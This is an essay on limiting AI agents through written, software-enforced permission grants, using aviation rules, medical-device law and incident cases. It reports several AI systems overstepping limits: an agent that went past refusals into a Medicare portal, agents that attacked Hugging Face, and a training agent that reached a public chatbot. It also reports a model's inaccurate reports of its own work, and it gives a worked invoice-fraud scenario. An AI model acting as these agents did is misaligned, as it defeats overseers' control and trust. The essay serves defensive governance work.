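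An agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first used the portal normally and went further after being denied some information. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

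The agent's task was harmless, and many companies would have approved it without much thought. But it specified only what to find out, not how. A grant for research should also list what the agent may do to get its answer, such as reading published pages and downloading published tables. It should state that a refused request ends that line of work and notifies a person.

Testers then need tasks that the agent can't finish without breaking a limit, and they should mark "I could not get this" as a pass. These tasks need a large sample of their own, as awkward invoices do.

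### When harmless grants add up

A captain rated on five aircraft can fly only one at a time, but an AI system can use all its grants at once. Several grants that are safe individually may together give it a power that nobody approved.

Suppose the invoice system does well and the company adds three more grants. Each looks less risky than paying bills because it moves no money.

| Grant | What the system creates | What it checks first |
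|---|---|---|
| Supplier set-up | A supplier record with bank details | The application form is complete |
| Ordering | A purchase order up to £2,000 | A member of staff asked for the goods |
| Deliveries | A delivery record | The delivery note matches the order |
| Invoices | A payment up to £2,000 | The supplier, order and delivery records all match the bill |

The company's rules still stop the system from paying new suppliers, and the company counts a supplier as new for 30 days.

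Suppose a thief gets into one employee's mailbox. He sends in an application form for an invented stationery firm and waits a month. Then he uses the mailbox to request £1,900 of printer toner, emails a delivery note, and sends a bill. The system finds a complete form, a request from a member of staff, a delivery note that matches the order and a bill that matches them all, so it pays. It has kept to all four grants, but the company has received nothing. Under the limit of £4,000 per supplier per week, the thief can do this twice a week. With five invented suppliers he can take £19,000 a week, which is under the £20,000 daily cap even if all ten payments go out on one day.

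The invoice grant was safe on its own because people created the records that the system checked. Once the system creates those records itself, a thief can email it false details to record, and checking the thief's invoice against them won't catch the fraud.

Testing will miss many problems of this kind because there are so many combinations of grants. A company with 50 grants has 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. The company can instead list which records each grant creates and which it relies on. If the 50 grants involve 30 kinds of record, the list has at most 1,500 entries, and simple software can search it for any chain of grants that leads to a payment without a person creating or confirming a record.

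The company can then put a person at the point on the route where checking takes the least time. If it takes on five new suppliers a week and a clerk spends 15 minutes phoning each one, on a number she has found independently, the check takes 75 minutes a week. Checking all 300 weekly bills would take far longer. Dividing the four grants among four vendors' products would help less, because a thief's paperwork could get past four systems as easily as one. Zheng and colleagues similarly warn that interactions between components can produce behaviour that no single component produces. Only the company can see all its grants together, so one named person there should approve additions to the list.

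### What each technical limit can guarantee

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, warns that poorly designed AI systems can open new routes for attackers when the systems have too much access, rely on untrusted inputs, or act automatically without adequate safeguards. Companies can reduce these risks in several distinct ways.

| Means | What it can guarantee if it works | What it cannot guarantee |
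|---|---|---|
| Task-scoped credentials | The system can open only what the current task needs | That it does the task correctly |
| Tool and data allow-lists | The system can't use anything missing from the list | That it uses listed tools and data properly |
| Spending limits | A maximum loss in a given period | That smaller losses are rare |
| Logs | A record of each action, if software outside the model writes it | That anyone reads it in time |
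| Refusals outside the scope | Nothing for certain, though they reduce the number of breaches | That a reworded request will also fail |
| Agent identity standards | Outsiders can check which system is acting and for whom | That the system behaves well |

A task-scoped credential works like a temporary key. When the invoice system starts processing a bill, separate software issues a key that opens that bill and its order and delivery records, and allows one payment of the matching amount. The key expires after, say, ten minutes. If the system tries to use it to open payroll records, the payroll software rejects it, whatever instructions the model has received.

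That is a much stronger limit than a sentence in a prompt, but it depends on the payroll software having no exploitable flaw. The Medicare portal also had access controls, and the agent got past them. The portal was old, and the responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. If a model is good at finding security flaws, a limit in software may be only as strong as the oldest program the model can reach. The company should therefore also restrict the system's network connection so that it can reach only the programs in the task.

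An allow-list of websites might not have prevented the Medicare incident, because an agent researching medical spending has a good reason to visit a Medicare statistics portal. The list would have had to cover actions as well as addresses. A cap on refused requests would also have been useful, because if software cut off an agent's access to a site after three refusals, a person could look at what it was trying to do before it got further.

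The most useful spending limits cover all of a system's grants together, since separate limits on each grant add up. Companies can also limit other actions across all grants, such as how many emails an agent sends in an hour or how many customer records it opens in a day.

Logs help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI could reconstruct the Medicare incident from its records, but according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it had documented the breach only by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It notified the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, about twelve weeks after the event, by writing to a public tip-off inbox. The message went unread for a day and a half, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard.

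Live monitoring is much faster, though people still have to respond. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. That delay would do little harm in the invoice system, because the bank holds each payment until the next afternoon, but it could do a lot if the agent could send emails, which nobody can recall.

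The log also has to come from the software that carries out each action. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports are a good reason not to let a model write the only account of its own work.

A model may refuse a request itself, or a separate filter may block its answer. In Weissman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 began to give prohibited advice in four of its answers about preventive care, but an apology then replaced the text, which looks like the work of a filter. Using both helps most when they fail on different requests. If the model accepts 5% of out-of-scope requests, the filter misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, 0.5% of those requests get through. If the filter runs on the same model and misses the same requests, up to 5% do.

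Agent identity standards would give agents a common way to prove who they are, much as a pilot carries a certificate that any inspector can check. A bank could confirm that a payment request came from the approved product and version, acting for the company, and reject any other request. This would stop impostors and make mistakes easier to trace, but only where the other side checks, so it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a website without presenting credentials.

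### How the law draws the line

Medical device law in the United States depends mainly on intended use, meaning what a maker offers its product for. Software whose advice a physician can check can be exempt, but under the FDA guidance that Weissman and colleagues applied, it is still a device if it issues specific directives or deals with emergencies. Software for patients that supports clinical decisions is always a device. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* notes that general chatbots would probably meet the criteria for a device if companies marketed them for clinical decisions.

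Chatbot companies avoid medical-device regulation by stating that their products are not for clinical use. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models carry disclaimers against using them for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them this way. The same answer about chest pain could therefore come from a regulated device or an unregulated chatbot, depending on what the maker says the product is for.

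A disclaimer is less convincing when the company builds a health product. In *AI in Medicine*, Martin and Peile (2026) argue that the FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as a medical device because its intended use already includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms. They are a student fellow and a law student writing for a Harvard health law centre.

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, argues in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025) that software should not be classed as a medical device merely because it can combine a patient's scans, notes and test results. He reports that many makers of electronic medical records left out useful analytical features to avoid review. If a tool informs clinicians rather than deciding for them and meets FDA criteria for design and validation, he would allow its sale without prior review and then check its results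 in practice.

Both complaints have merit. Under intended-use law, the records companies had to narrow what their products could do, but the chatbot companies narrowed only their claims. Regulators could correct for this by looking at how people use a product after it goes on sale, and by treating widespread clinical use that a company knows about as evidence of the company's intent.

Even a product that a company openly sells for one medical task is hard to assess. The European Union's device rules require a manufacturer to identify, estimate and control the risks of its product. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general abilities a model keeps after specialised training conflict with this approach. A manufacturer can list the ways a blood-pressure monitor might fail, but it can hardly list every question a patient might type.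 Weissman and colleagues suggest that the FDA could authorise "generalized" decision support, or firms instead of individual products, but they concede that nobody knows the best way to assess systems with such a broad purpose.

The EU AI Act adds duties that apply to general-purpose models whatever their use. Developers must document a model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, secure the models against theft or attack and report serious incidents. These duties are the closest legal equivalent to aviation's requirements for the pilot as a person, because they apply to the model in every product.

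Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that puts an ordinary product to a high-risk use can take on the duties of the product's maker. If the company used its invoice system to rank job applicants, for example, it could no longer treat the vendor as solely responsible for how well the system ranked them.

Neither approach covers the four grants that together let a thief set up a fake supplier. The model's developer doesn't know about the grants, and each use looks ordinary on its own. Until regulators look at combinations of grants, the company's own list of them is the only check.

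Australia is considering rules that depend less on what a company intended. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review after the Medicare incident, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly, and it expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company did not take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. Existing law has had little visible effect. The police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

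A failure-to-prevent offence suits general-purpose models because a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone intended the agent to break in. Liability would depend largely on what courts accepted as reasonable steps to prevent it. A written grant with technical limits, tests and logs would be good evidence of these steps, unlike a one-line instruction.

### Are narrow grants fictions?

A critic could say that the company has approved a system that can do almost anything, and that approving it only for invoices doesn't change what it can do. GPT-4 broke a clear written rule in every simulated emergency, and the agent in Australia worked around the portal's refusals. On this view, a narrow grant is worse than none, because managers who trust the limit will supervise less.

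The criticism holds for any grant that exists only as an instruction to the model, but it is weaker against narrow grants in general. A type rating works because airlines, insurers and inspectors act on it, even though it doesn't physically stop a pilot from flying other aircraft. A grant can work in the same way even if the model ignores it.

A written grant still makes clear who is responsible. If the invoice system emails the company's customer list to a stranger, the company can ask the vendor how a product without an outgoing email tool sent an email. Without a written grant, the vendor could reply that the company asked for help with its accounts and received it.

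A grant enforced by software also limits the damage a fault can do. In the earlier example of a fault that ran from Monday to Friday, the company could lose at most £60,000. If the system had held the finance manager's login, the same fault could have emptied the account.

The company can check how much of a grant is enforceable by crossing out every term that depends on the model's cooperation. In the invoice grant, the payment limits, the locked bank details and the one-day hold would remain. The rule that the system must treat email text as information, never as instructions, would go, so the remaining terms have to be strict enough to contain a system that breaks it. For an AI office assistant with a web browser, an email account and its user's password, almost nothing would remain, so a person should keep approving its actions.

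## Rechecking, updating and withdrawing a grant

Software can enforce the limits of a grant, but the grant still rests on past tests, as a pilot's privileges do. A captain who passed her checkride in January may have lost some skill by December, so the FAA makes many privileges lapse unless the pilot keeps using them and passing checks. An AI model doesn't lose skill through disuse, but it changes in other ways, and the company needs rules for handling those changes and for withdrawing a grant.

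### How pilots keep their privileges

Four US regulations contain most of the rules. eCFR's *§ 61.57 Recent flight experience* covers landings and instrument flying, and eCFR's *§ 61.56 Flight review* covers a regular session with an instructor. Angle of Attack's *§ 61.58 Pilot-in-Command Proficiency Check for Multi-Crew and Turbojet Aircraft* reproduces the rule for jets and aircraft that need two pilots. FAA's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks* covers airlines. The regulations rarely state their purpose, so the last column gives the most likely purpose.

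| Rule | What the pilot needs | Risk it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Recent landings | To carry passengers, three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days, in the same class and, where the aircraft needs a type rating, the same type. Night flights need their own three, to a full stop. | Clumsy handling near the ground |
| Recent instrument flying | Six approaches, plus practice at holding and tracking a course, in the past six months, in any aircraft of the same category | Losing track of position or procedure in cloud |
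| Flight review | At least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground with an instructor every 24 months | Bad habits and outdated knowledge of the rules |
| Proficiency check for captains of jets and two-pilot aircraft | A check every 12 months in any such aircraft, and every 24 months in each type | Mishandling emergencies, which ordinary flights rarely include |
| Airline captains' checks | A check in the type every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course in the past six | The same, with far more passengers at risk |

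Most of these privileges lapse without anyone deciding to withdraw them. A private pilot who hasn't landed for 90 days may not carry passengers until she has flown three circuits alone. If her instrument practice has lapsed for more than six months, she has to pass a check. The rule for airline pilots is stricter. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, an airline pilot who misses her three required landings must make three more in front of a check pilot, with a simulated engine failure on one take-off.

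A proficiency check is also less strict than the original checkride. The examiner may train an airline pilot during the check and let her try again, but if she still fails, the airline must not use her until she passes.

FAA's *Pilot-in-Command Proficiency Checks in Accordance with § 61.58* (2012) explains that a check in one jet satisfies the 12-month rule for every other jet the pilot flies, but the pilot must pass the 24-month check in each type. A pilot with four jet ratings therefore needs about two checks a year instead of four. Each check is evidence about her general fitness to command a jet as well as her ability to fly that type.

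### How fast flying skills fade

The evidence suggests that unused skills fade within months, some much faster than others. For the FAA study *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification*, Childs, Spears and Prophet (1983) retested new private pilots on the manoeuvres they had performed for their certificates. Performance fell significantly on every task except one that involved using a checklist. Among pilots who had no further training, nearly all the decline came in the first eight months. At the 24-month test, every pilot failed to acknowledge at least one instruction from air traffic control.

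Only 21 of the original 42 pilots were still available for the last test, and all were inexperienced, so the size of the decline may not apply to airline captains. The decline still suggests that 24 months is a long gap between reviews for someone who rarely flies. The FAA tells instructors to treat the review's minimum hours as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The pilots had a moderate sense of their overall proficiency at eight months, but couldn't predict which tasks they would do badly. Their written test scores didn't predict their errors in the air either.

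Experienced pilots seem to keep their manual flying skills longer than their mental skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various kinds of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and control were mostly intact, even though only two ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director. They had more trouble working out where the aircraft was without a map display and noticing failed instruments. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

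Casner and colleagues connect this pattern to a 1971 experiment in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept their control skills but lost much of their grasp of procedures. They see that finding reflected in today's rules, which let a pilot flying alone in clear weather go almost two years without practice, but one flying on instruments only six months.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, is less reassuring, concluding that cockpit automation erodes hand skills too. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 A320 and 737 pilots in three equal groups: current, 6 to 12 months out of practice, and 12 to 24 months out of practice. Knowledge of how the automation works seemed to fade more than other knowledge, and skill at gathering information faded more than skill at planning. With eight pilots in each group, these findings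 are tentative, and time away did not explain all of the decline.

### What changes in an AI system

A fixed model doesn't lose skill through lack of practice. If the invoice system receives no foreign-currency bills for a year, it will handle the next one no better or worse than before. Requiring it to process three such bills every 90 days would therefore achieve very little.

The 90-day rule makes more sense for the clerks. Like the pilots Casner and colleagues studied, they watch a system do work that they may one day have to take back. Each clerk could process a morning's bills by hand every quarter, including some that the system would normally pass to a person.

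For the system itself, the company has to watch for four kinds of change. The vendor may update the model or retire it. Someone may edit its instructions or its tools. Other software the system depends on, such as the accounts package, may change. The cases it handles may also change, as when a tax rate rises or a new kind of fraud appears.

An update can change a model's behavior without changing its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of coding answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The model had not necessarily become worse at programming, but most of its code would have failed in software that ran it automatically.

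The company can detect unannounced changes by running the same 50 old invoices every Monday and having a program compare the answers with the previous week's. A change that altered 5% of answers would have a 92% chance of showing up on the first Monday, but one that altered 1% would have only a 39% chance.

Slow changes in the cases need fresh samples instead, and the rule for jets is a good model for this. If the company rechecks each of its 50 tasks every two years and spreads the checks evenly, it will check about one task a fortnight. Each check also tests the underlying model, so a fault that affects all the tasks is likely to appear well before any particular task's next check. Tate and colleagues argue that a system that keeps learning after delivery may have no "end of test phase".

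### Same pilot, variant or new applicant

When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the company could treat it as the same model, as a variant that needs a short test on the differences, or as a new model that has to qualify from the start. The choice determines how much testing the company has to pay for, and vendors will usually prefer one of the first two.

A model counts as the same pilot only if its internal settings are unchanged. Changing its tools or instructions is then like giving a known captain a modified aircraft. Her general skill remains, so testers can concentrate on what the modification affects.

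Putting a new model in the same product is more like changing the captain than modifying the aircraft. The version number is a poor guide to how different the new model is, because the vendor chose it. Engineers who add seats to an aircraft know what they altered, but retraining a model can shift its behaviour on tasks nobody meant to change, and the vendor may have no list of what changed. A new model should therefore count as a new applicant by default, for both competence and disposition.

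The argument against this default is that most updates probably improve the product, and a company that delays each one will keep using software with old faults, including security flaws. If the old and new versions agree on nearly every one of several hundred cases, evaluating the new version from scratch also throws away useful evidence.

The FAA lets an airline ask to count landings in one aircraft towards the recent-experience requirement for another from the same manufacturer. The airline has to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, and the FAA can end the arrangement at any time. A vendor could likewise earn lighter testing for an update by showing that the old and new versions agree closely on unseen cases. Only the competence tests should be lightened, and the new model should still need its own whole-model assessment of conduct.

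### Change control plans for medical devices

The FDA can settle such questions before a device changes. Normally a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is slow for AI, which makers may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

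For a program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make. One might be retraining the program so that it also works with a second brand of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. The protocol sets out which data it will use, how it will retrain the program, which tests the new version must pass and at what mark, and how it will release the update and inform users.
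3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and may ask for changes before authorising both.
5. When the manufacturer retrains the program, it runs the tests in the protocol. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application and keeps the records. If it fails, the old version stays in use.
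6. A change outside the plan goes back through the ordinary rules. If the manufacturer departs from its own protocol, the FDA can treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

The changes must also keep the device within its intended use. A stroke program could not become a tumour program through a plan.

The main strength of this approach is that the manufacturer commits to a pass mark before it has spent money on an update and wants to release it. But the manufacturer still runs its own tests, and a plan works only for changes that someone can describe in advance. A firm that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model can't predict what the next version of that model will do differently, though it can at least specify which tests that version must pass.

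A plan should also require each new version to match both the first approved version and the latest one. Otherwise, the product could drift as the 737 did.

### Five changes to the invoice system

The company can write its own plan and attach it to the grant. The table below sorts five likely changes. The hours are based on a person spending five minutes on each case that needs review, and on a full test of 299 ordinary bills, 299 awkward or fraudulent ones and 50 staged tests of conduct.

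| Change | Test | What the company does | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance manager lowers the limit from £2,000 to £1,500 per invoice | None | Confirms that the payment software rejects a bill for £1,501 | About 0 |
| The largest supplier adopts a new invoice layout | Partial | A clerk checks the next 59 bills in that layout before the bank releases the money | 5 |
| The vendor rewrites the instructions on matching part numbers | Partial | Reruns the 299 ordinary bills, reviews the 20 or so answers that differ, and repeats the conduct tests | 6 |
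| The system gains outgoing email, to ask suppliers for missing order numbers | Full | Runs every test, then puts the system back under supervision | 54 |
| The vendor replaces the model | Full | Does the same, and obtains a new assessment of the model's conduct | 54 |

Treating all five as major changes would take 270 hours, and the sorted plan takes about 119.

Lowering the limit needs no new test because the system will handle only bills of a kind it has already handled. The new layout affects one supplier, so 59 bills in that layout are good evidence of how the system handles it, but little evidence about other suppliers. Nobody at the company chose the new layout, and a plan that covered only the vendor's updates would miss it.

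Outgoing email is probably the most dangerous item on the list, though it looks like a minor convenience. The system may match bills as well as before, but a thief could now correspond with it, and the bank's hold on payments can't undo a sent email.

The plan should require the full test for any change it doesn't mention. Otherwise the vendor and the finance manager, who both want the update, will decide the change's category under pressure.

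### When a vendor expands a tool after approval

Even a careful plan fails if nobody applies it. Michelle Mello, the Stanford health law professor who examined Utah's contract with Doctronic, worries that vendors will alter a tool after a hospital has adopted it, and that the changes will get less scrutiny than the original purchase did, a problem known as scope creep. For example, a hospital's committee might approve a program that writes consultation notes, and a later update might add suggested diagnoses. Because the hospital already has a contract and trained staff, no one submits a new request, and the committee never reviews the update.

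For the invoice system, the equivalent might be a free feature that sets up new suppliers automatically. Letting the same system set up suppliers and pay their invoices would remove one of the company's main protections against fraud.

Vendors have good reasons to update products quickly, and a hospital with two people to review dozens of tools can't hold a full meeting over every release. The contract can remove much of this work by requiring the vendor to ship new features switched off, describe each change in writing, and let the customer stay on the old version for a fixed period. The customer should also compare the product with the written grant once a year, one tool and one permission at a time, because many small additions may each have looked too minor to report.

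### What should trigger withdrawal

An airline pilot who fails a check stays off the roster until she passes another, and her employer doesn't have to prove that she is dangerous. The FAA can also suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate. An appeal to the NTSB usually puts the order on hold until the case is decided, but an emergency order takes effect immediately.

The invoice system needs the same range of responses, because a misread figure and a falsified log are very different problems.

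| Trigger | Response | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yearly renewal date passes without a recheck | The grant lapses | Nobody: the software enforces the date | Automatic |
| A clerk's sample contains more errors than the grant allows | A clerk reviews every payment again | Finance manager | Same day |
| A payment goes to the wrong account | Payments stop, then resume under full review until someone finds the cause | Any clerk stops them, and only the finance manager restarts them | Minutes |
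| The log records a check that the system never made | Every task on the same model stops | Any clerk, and then the person who oversees all the company's grants | Minutes |

It is reasonable to make the system easier to stop than to restart, because a false alarm costs much less than a serious fault could. If the system is paused for a day, clerks must handle 60 bills at five minutes each, which takes about five hours and costs perhaps £125. A serious fault could cost the full daily limit of £20,000. If no later check would recover the money, pausing is worth it whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 0.6%.

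The person who can restart the system should not be someone whose budget depends on it. In a small firm, that person may have to be the outside accountant.

### Grounding every copy at once

Withdrawing a model's grant is more like grounding an aircraft type than failing a single captain, because every copy of the model shares the same faults. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in this way.

In January 2013, the FAA grounded the US fleet of Boeing 787s after batteries overheated on two of the aircraft and one battery caught fire. Other regulators followed. The 787 returned to service in April, although investigators had still not established why the batteries failed. Boeing had redesigned them and enclosed each one in a steel box that would contain a fire and vent the smoke outside. Engineers may often be unable to explain exactly why an AI model did something. A similar approach would let the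 system return to service once strong external limits could contain a repeat of the failure.

Grounding a type also depends on everyone who operates it hearing about the fault. If 200 companies use the same invoice product, and each has a 1% chance of noticing a hidden fault in a given week, one company alone would probably take over a year to find it. But there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will notice it in the first week. The contract should require the vendor to pass on each customer's report of a serious fault to all its other customers within a day or so.

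The suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, is a clear example of a regulator withdrawing autonomy from a whole fleet. In August 2023, after several collisions, including one with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet while the department investigated. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. Then, treating the collision as minor, the car tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

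Pulling over is supposed to be the safe way for a driverless car to end a trip. The fault in Cruise's cars was in their software, so the whole fleet had it, and the company recalled 950 vehicles to correct it. Waymo, which used different software, kept carrying passengers.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the department's claim that it had withheld video of the dragging, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. A software fix could address the cars' lack of competence but not the company's conduct.

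The department let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver, which in effect moved the company back a stage. Cruise could still gather evidence for a return, but it never resumed its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Pauses that developers chose themselves

In 2026 AI developers withdrew some of their own systems' freedom. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a week earlier. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described halting outside cybersecurity evaluations and pausing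 its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI began a much broader pause in September, after an agent in training reached a public chatbot.

Developers can act faster than regulators. OpenAI stopped the September run within hours, while California took three weeks to act against Cruise, and no outside regulator could have seen the alert as soon as OpenAI did. The companies' willingness to stop valuable work also counts in their favour.

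But each developer decided for itself when the danger was serious enough to warrant a pause and when it had passed. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a standard outsiders can't check. A developer can also change its own rules. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A captain who feels unfit should ground herself, but the FAA doesn't leave the decision entirely to her. Developers likewise need an outside body that can impose a pause and set the conditions for ending it.

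These were also mostly pauses in training and testing, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a developer withdraws a system that customers use every day.

### When people depend on the system

A smaller case gives some idea of how withdrawing a model can disrupt its users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI could have given notice because there was no safety emergency, but a fault often leaves no time for notice.

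Cruise's passengers could take a taxi or a bus, but patients in Utah who rely on a chatbot to renew blood pressure tablets may have no doctor's appointment for weeks. Stopping the tablets could do them more harm than the chatbot's fault would. A regulator who knows this will hesitate to withdraw the grant, which weakens the threat of withdrawal. The state could reduce the problem by requiring a company to show, before it expands, that its doctors could take over every request for a month.

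The invoice system pays 300 bills a week, which would take a clerk 25 hours. If the company keeps only ten clerk hours a week in reserve, the clerks can pay 120 bills and the backlog grows by 180 a week. Most suppliers allow 30 days, so stopping the system for a week would do little damage as long as the clerks paid the most urgent bills first. By the end of the fourth week, 720 bills would be waiting and many would be overdue.

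If the fault is in the system's competence, the company can let it keep preparing payments but have a clerk approve each one, which takes less time than preparing them from the paper documents. This doesn't work if a thief has gained control of the system or its log is false, because the clerk couldn't trust the records she relied on. The company can also return to an older approved version if the vendor still supports it and it doesn't have the same fault.

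The company can test how well this works by switching the system off without warning for one day each quarter. The clerks practice paying bills manually, and the finance manager learns how many they can pay in a day.
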